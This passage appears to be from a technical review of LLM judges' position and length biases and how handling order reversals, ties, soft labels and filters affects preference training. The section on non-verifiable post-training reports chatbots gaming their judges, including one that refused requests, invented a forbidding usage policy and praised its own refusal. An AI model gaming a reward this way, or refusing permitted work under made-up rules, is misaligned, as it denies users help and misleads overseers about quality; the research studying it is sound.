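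Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't test Luce's axiom. Bakshi and colleagues therefore asked four LLM judges to choose the best of three answers. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one chatbot instead of an unrelated model, it took votes mainly from the chatbot it resembled. The log-odds of judges choosing the other chatbot over the copied one rose by 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. But when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, the average shift was only 0.03 and could be due to chance, although two of the judges still showed a clear effect. Related chatbots tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which may account for much of the pooled result.

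Reward models score individual responses to a given prompt, so it is unclear whether they have the same problem. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two samples from the same model, using about 177,000 human comparisons of summaries. They found a multiplier of only 1.02 in the part of the data used to train reward models, and they consider the result inconclusive.

### Edits that should change the verdict

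A judge can fit a one-dimensional model perfectly and still measure the wrong quality. Chen and colleagues test for this directly by making small edits to texts. Some edits leave the relevant quality unchanged, and S is the share of these for which the verdict correctly stays the same. Others change that quality, and R is the share of these for which the verdict correctly changes. As with placebo pairs and known differences, a judge has to pass both tests, since one that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0.

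The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Meaningful edits included removing a condition, deleting a "may" and extending a result to a wider population. A type of edit counted only if at least three quarters of annotator judgments agreed, and the majority had to confirm each edit's intended effect. The judges graded each claim, and the researchers set the cut-off so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

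Seven judges averaged 0.945 for S but only 0.319 for R, so they missed about two-thirds of the changes that people noticed. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56%. The judges caught 38% of the changes that made a claim cover more cases, but only 26% of those that made it sound more certain. They caught only 21% of deleted hedges, although deleting a "may" can make a cautious claim false.

Part of the low R comes from the strict cut-off. In signal-detection terms, R is the hit rate and 1 − S is the false-alarm rate, so the average R and S correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. A judge with that sensitivity and a neutral cut-off would catch 71% of the meaningful edits but also change its verdict on 29% of the harmless ones. The judges therefore have some ability to detect meaningful edits, but they can't catch most of them without many false alarms.

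The high S also does not rule out a strong length bias, because S covers only format, tone and clause order. Chen and colleagues excluded the edits that changed length because the annotators could not agree on them. The judges assessed single claims, so their results may differ when they compare whole responses.

Agreement with human labels, the usual evidence that a judge is valid, may not show that the judge evaluates the content. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench. RewardBench's designers had tried to keep longer responses from winning, but this made the shorter response the correct one in 59.7% of pairs. The predictors did worst on RM-Bench, at 54.7%, where every pair appears in three styles. Chen and colleagues had expected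 human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that depend on how each response was produced, yet the predictors did best on MT-Bench. The researchers can't tell whether their reasoning is incomplete or the human voters were largely choosing by length.

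## What these controls change in alignment training labels

A judge that names the same winner in both orders leaves no doubt about which preference label to store. If the winner changes when the responses swap places, the developer has four options:

- Keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree.
- Record the reversed pair as a tie.
- Store a soft label, which is a probability such as 0.6 instead of a winner, averaged over the two orders.
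- Keep both verdicts, note which response came first, and fit a model with an order term.

Most of these practices are already a few years old. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) counted contradictory verdicts as a draw, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used soft labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) averaged each response's score over the two orders and labeled the response with the higher average as preferred. More recently, *TUR-DPO* (2026) keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them less weight. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to the pairs whose verdicts agree and reports the others separately, because a reversal means that the judge can't resolve the comparison.

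### One judge, four sets of scores

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with a constant order effect b, and its verdicts in the two orders are independent. The three possible outcomes for a pair then occur in the ratio

A wins both : reversal : B wins both = e^(2·gap) : e^gap × (e^b + e^−b) : 1

The order effect appears only in the middle term, so even a large one does not change the log-odds among agreeing verdicts. But those log-odds are twice the real quality gap. The table shows the gap a well-fitted reward model would learn under each treatment when b is 1.

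| Treatment | Judge's gap is 0.4 | Judge's gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing verdicts only | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Reversals as ties, in Davidson's model | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Reversals as half a win for each response | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| Soft label, averaging the probabilities | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| Model with an order term | 0.40 | 2.00 |

Davidson's model belongs in the table because it fits reversals exactly. Its tie term and the middle term are both proportional to e^gap here.

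Most of these differences are only differences of scale. Doubling every score has the same effect on the trained chatbot as halving the penalty strength β, which developers tune anyway. Even the averaged labels nearly preserve proportions, with the larger gap 5.3 times the smaller one instead of 5 times. So the choice of treatment should matter less than the effort spent on it suggests if the judge's only fault is a constant order effect. It matters more when the order effect depends on the items, or when the treatment changes which pairs the chatbot learns from.

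### What the filter keeps

Keeping only the pairs where both verdicts agree leaves a larger share of pairs with wide quality gaps. With an order effect of b = 1 and a quality gap of 0.4, the better response wins both comparisons 28% of the time and the worse one 13% of the time. The filter therefore keeps 41% of these pairs, and 69% of the kept labels are correct. At a gap of 2, it keeps 71% of pairs, and 98% of the kept labels are correct. An order effect of 1 is about as strong as GPT-4o-mini's on news summaries when estimated with the shortcut formula ½ ln(F/S), and nearly twice as strong as the estimate *BayesJudge* gets from its full model (−0.57).

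If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, close pairs make up only 37% of what remains after filtering. The share of correct labels rises to 87%, from 71% with one call in random order. Out of 10,000 pairs, the filter removes about 2,200 wrong labels and the same number of correct ones, because when the judge's choice reverses with the order, a random-order label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

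These figures assume that the judge's noise varies independently from call to call. Many judges are highly repeatable, so their errors may instead repeat whenever they judge the same pair. If all the noise repeated in this way, the filter would keep 55% of the close pairs, with 64% of those labelled correctly, and 78% of the easier pairs, with 94% labelled correctly. It would still favour easy pairs but catch fewer errors.

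How much data the filter removes depends on the judge. Feng and colleagues swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. A developer using Llama would lose about three-quarters of the dataset. The lost pairs would mostly be close ones, which are common when one model writes both responses. *TUR-DPO* looks for difficult pairs, matching the top-ranked response with a rejected one that is almost as likely under the starting model, so a strict filter would tend to remove the pairs it selects.

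The filter also amplifies a lasting bias as much as it amplifies real differences in quality. If a judge picks a padded answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time, 69% of its agreeing verdicts favour the padded one, and the false advantage doubles from 0.41 to 0.81 in log-odds. A developer who adopts the filter without raising β will get a chatbot that pads more.

### Training on ties

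Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens to near-equal pairs in training. In two of their experiments, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The larger of the two translation datasets had about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts.

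One study compared three ways of treating tied pairs in training. Leaving them out gave better translations and summaries than including them with a forced winner, which supports the common practice of discarding close pairs. Including them as ties, with direct preference optimisation adapted to either Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, gave results about as good as leaving them out and kept the model closer to its starting version.

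Leaving out ties caused a less visible problem. The model trained only on clear pairs still predicted strong preferences between new, nearly equal translations. The gaps between its implied scores had a standard deviation of 13.2 in log-odds, which means near-certainty about tiny differences. With ties in the training data, the standard deviation was 1.3 for Rao and Kupper's version and 2.0 for Davidson's. A chatbot trained on labels with the ties removed could likewise become overconfident about small differences.

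The ties in this experiment came from close quality scores, not from order reversals, so they were probably less noisy than a judge's would be. Chen and colleagues also set Davidson's tie parameter to 1, so equal responses tie half the time, as they would for a judge with independent verdicts and no order effect. With an order effect of b = 1, verdicts on equal responses reverse 61% of the time, and the parameter should be (e^b + e^−b)/2 ≈ 1.54. A developer could calculate this value from a sample of swapped pairs, though no published training experiment seems to do so.

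Ties cause a different problem in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others, so a group with identical rewards gives the model nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist. Ratings produced fewer equal rewards in all eight settings, and models trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though ratings made the judge less accurate on medical questions. Most of the gains were small, but they show that a labelling method can improve training even if it does worse on a judge benchmark.

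### Training on soft labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested soft labels with more than 40,000 response pairs in each of its main datasets. A large model, PaLM 2-L, judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They then trained a smaller model in three ways:

- Hard labels keep only the winner, as in ordinary direct preference optimisation.
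- Plain soft labels ask the model to match the judge's probability.
- Geometric averaging multiplies the model's score gap in the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label, so a pair at 50% has no influence.

The table shows how often the trained models beat responses from PaLM 2-L.

| Task | Hard labels | Plain soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
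| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Plain soft labels did worse than hard labels on three of the four tasks. Against GPT-4's everyday plans, soft labels scored 36% and hard labels 66%. Yet the model trained on plain soft labels was the best on average at predicting which response the judge would prefer. The paper's explanation is that matching probabilities and writing well are different goals. A chatbot usually outputs its most likely response, and that response can be poor even when the model fits the data well. Lee and colleagues separate the two goals by training a reward model on soft labels and then maximising its scores in a second stage, so this result may not apply to their method.

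Geometric averaging also shifts training toward easy pairs, and more strongly than the filter does. With b = 1, the averaged probabilities for gaps of 0.4 and 2 are 0.58 and 0.84, so the multipliers are 0.16 and 0.68. Early in training, a close pair therefore has less than a quarter of the influence of an easy one, whereas the filter keeps close pairs at more than half the rate of easy ones.

PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any bias it has would look like an improvement. All three methods used labels averaged over both presentation orders, so the experiment compares ways of using averaged labels but can't show whether the averaging helped.

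Soft labels also depend on the judge's outputs reflecting uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' outputs across the two response orders and found fewer extreme differences when the judge answered without reasoning first, even in cases where the average difference grew.

### The missing experiment

Lee and colleagues trained reward models on order-averaged soft labels from PaLM 2, then used those reward models to train chatbots. They did the same with human labels and had people compare the results. People preferred the AI-labelled model to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful conversation, compared with 73% and 64% for the human-labelled model. They had no significant preference between the two trained models. Balanced AI labels can evidently support useful training, but the study only compared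 them with human labels, so it doesn't show how well labels from a single call in random order would have worked.

Several later studies improved both the judge and the model trained with it. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), giving an image judge explicit criteria reduced its position bias and raised its agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Training an image generator with this judge raised the generator's score on the GenEval benchmark from 0.66 to 0.80. Because the criteria changed both accuracy and position bias, the gain can't be credited to either one alone. *ConsistRM* (2026) trained a judge partly on its own consistent answers. This raised the judge's order consistency by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the result doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with that judge would improve.

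Experiments with other filters give mixed results:

- *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose label a separate reward model disputed. Models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks.
- *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) kept pairs on which human annotators had reported being confident. This improved two measures modestly and slightly lowered a third.
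- *Users as Annotators* (2025) dropped the least attentive fifth of its annotators. The trained model's win rate against its starting version rose from 63% to 67%, although the annotators were simulated.

None of these filters uses order, and the first may work by adding a second model's judgment. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they label the same pairs in each of the four ways, train a chatbot on each version and ask people to compare the results. More often, they show that the labels change but do not test how this affects the trained chatbot. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports that reordering a list of criteria changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge it tested, and calls for research on how this affects training.

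The experiment would need to be large. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that with one judge, balanced order and 500 prompts, two systems' win rates against a common baseline have to differ by about 10 percentage points before the difference is reliable. Of 53 win-rate improvements in published papers, 37 were too small to be reliable given the number of prompts used. The gains from geometric averaging in the table above are only two to three points. Comparing the trained models directly is more sensitive, and in those comparisons geometric averaging won about 70% of the time on average.

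### Errors that average out and errors that a chatbot can use

If each label flips at random with probability ε, near-even preferences keep their direction, but detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when ε = 20%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons in which random noise had changed 34% of the labels. The improvement with scale predicted by its theory still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser. The theory also requires more comparisons when labels are noisy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of its training labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three-quarters. It fell to 53%, about the level of guessing, only when all the labels were random.

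Random errors are harmful in a limited dataset because a reward model can learn accidental patterns from them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on 10,000 or 20,000 labels from a trusted scorer, with and without 25% random noise. The researchers then generated many responses and selected those that the reward model scored highest. Past a certain point, stronger selection lowered the trusted scorer's ratings of the selected responses. This reward hacking occurred even with clean labels, but it was worse when labels were noisy, and both clean and noisy datasets did better with more labels.

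More data doesn't correct an error that always favours the same kind of response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that training a chatbot can make such an error more visible. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the opposite, which would mean that collecting more AI labels doesn't correct their main fault.

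Position bias is unusual because a developer can turn it from a systematic error into noise by randomising the order of the answers, unless the order effect depends on something in the text, such as citations. A chatbot can learn to write longer answers, but it can't choose whether the judge reads its answer first. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order when it collects rewards for this reason. It also shows how misleading a fixed order can be, since one judge, RRM-7B, was correct on 75.8% of an instruction-following test in the original order and 29.6% with every pair swapped, an average of 52.7%.

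Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the Liu of *OSCAR*) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that chatbots can learn to exploit the biases that remain. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a trusted judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained chatbots to score highly with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges answered without reasoning, every chatbot eventually earned nearly the maximum score from its own judge while its score from the trusted judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this, and penalizing chatbots for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it.

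Agreement with the trusted judge did not predict which judges would fail. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given a checklist for each prompt, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90, but the chatbots trained with it still exploited it. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned reached only 0.86, yet the chatbots trained with it also scored highly with the trusted judge. The researchers read the outputs and found that one chatbot had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the chatbot's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

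Judging pairs instead of single responses gave much the same result, but training took about six times as long. Swapping the order of the responses would not stop a trick that works in either position. People exposed the trick by reading the responses.

### Labels with real cycles

A reward model's scores can't represent a cycle, but a preference model can if it adds a term that changes sign when the two responses swap roles:

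log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + (u_A v_B − v_A u_B)

Here u and v are two extra numbers for each response. If three responses have equal scores and their (u, v) points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time.

With such preferences there may be no best response to train toward. Training can instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no single response beats more than half the time. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* lists several methods of this kind among the extensions of direct preference optimisation. The equilibrium can differ sharply from a ranking by Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Bradley-Terry scores put A first because it has the best average record. But the equilibrium mixture is two-thirds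 C and one-sixth each A and B, because C beats A and loses only narrowly to B.

*ELSPR* (2025) instead removes training data that produces cycles. An LLM judge trained on the remaining data had fewer cycles and agreed better with people, which suggests that many of the cycles were errors. The study doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on such labels improves, or whether a cyclic model would have made better use of them. The possible gain also looks small for ordinary label sets. In Xu and colleagues' study, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, at most 3% of the instructions produced an intransitive result once near-ties no longer counted. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't show cycles, because a cycle needs at least three responses.

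### The price of 10,000 pairs

The figures in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* imply a cost of about $3.60 per 1,000 single-call comparisons with GPT-5.5. At that price, a developer could label 10,000 pairs once each in random order for $36, or in both orders for $72.

A third possibility is to examine the judge thoroughly on 500 pairs and label the other 9,500 cheaply:

| Part | Calls | What it measures |
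|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs, three calls in each order | 3,000 | Order effect and noise |
| 100 placebo pairs with different wording, both orders | 200 | False preferences |
| 100 pairs with a known difference, both orders | 200 | Sensitivity |
| A third response for 100 prompts, compared with the other two, three calls in each order | 1,200 | Circular triads |
| 9,500 pairs, one call in random order | 9,500 | Labels for training |
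| Total | 14,100 | |

Running the judge costs about $51. It costs more to have people confirm that the placebo pairs are equal and the known differences are real. If two people check each of those 200 pairs at $1 per judgment, that adds $400. *TUR-DPO* similarly calibrates its judge on 200 examples per subject area, each with two human labels.

The audit can also improve the labels that the judge gives only once. Each of them records which response came first, so the developer can put the estimated order effect into the reward model's loss:

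loss = −ln[1/(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l + b))] if the winner came first
loss = −ln[1/(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l − b))] if the winner came second

With the right b, this correction recovers the judge's full quality gap from one call per pair. For the mixed dataset above, a single pass over 500 swapped pairs estimates b as 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. But if b varies with the content, the correction can favour one kind of response, and the developer needs to judge the affected pairs in both orders.

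Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders costs $36 more than judging them once, which is hardly worth saving. For a million pairs, the difference is $3,600, while the audit still costs about $17 in calls and $400 in human work. Long transcripts or judges that reason at length would raise all the call costs.

### More pairs or more calls

Suppose a developer wants to learn from many pairs how much some feature, such as a worked example, helps a response. Score each verdict +1 or −1 and assume that wins are about evenly split. One verdict then has a variance of 1, and the average of two verdicts in opposite orders has a variance of 1 − R, where R is the reversal rate. Let c be the cost of preparing a new pair, measured in judge calls. A second call is a better use of money than more pairs only if

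(1 − R)(c + 2) < c + 1, which simplifies to c > (1 − 2R)/R

| Reversal rate | A second call pays if a new pair costs more than |
|---|---|
| 4% | 23 calls |
| 10% | 8 calls |
| 17% | 3.9 calls |
| 25% | 2 calls |
| 40% | half a call |
| 50% or more | nothing |

If generating each response costs as much as judging the pair, c is 2, and the second call is worthwhile only when the judge reverses on more than a quarter of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reversed on MT-Bench, so with either judge, adding more pairs would be better for varied responses. For small revisions of one text, like the ad placements, the two options would be about equal. The same formula applies to repeating a call in the same order, with R replaced by the rate at which repeats disagree. That rate is usually lower, so repeating a call is usually less useful than swapping the order.

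A pair with two verdicts still counts as one pair. *What Proves You Wrong* warns that treating the verdicts as independent doubles the apparent sample size, and a training set that lists each pair twice has the same problem.

The formula covers only random error. Adding more pairs or calls does not remove a judge's preference for padding, so any money spent on that problem has to go toward human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, and Cai and colleagues ran some of their tests with only 60 to 300 human labels. It is not yet safe to rely on such methods, since Lee and colleagues trained on both kinds of label and did no better than with human labels alone.
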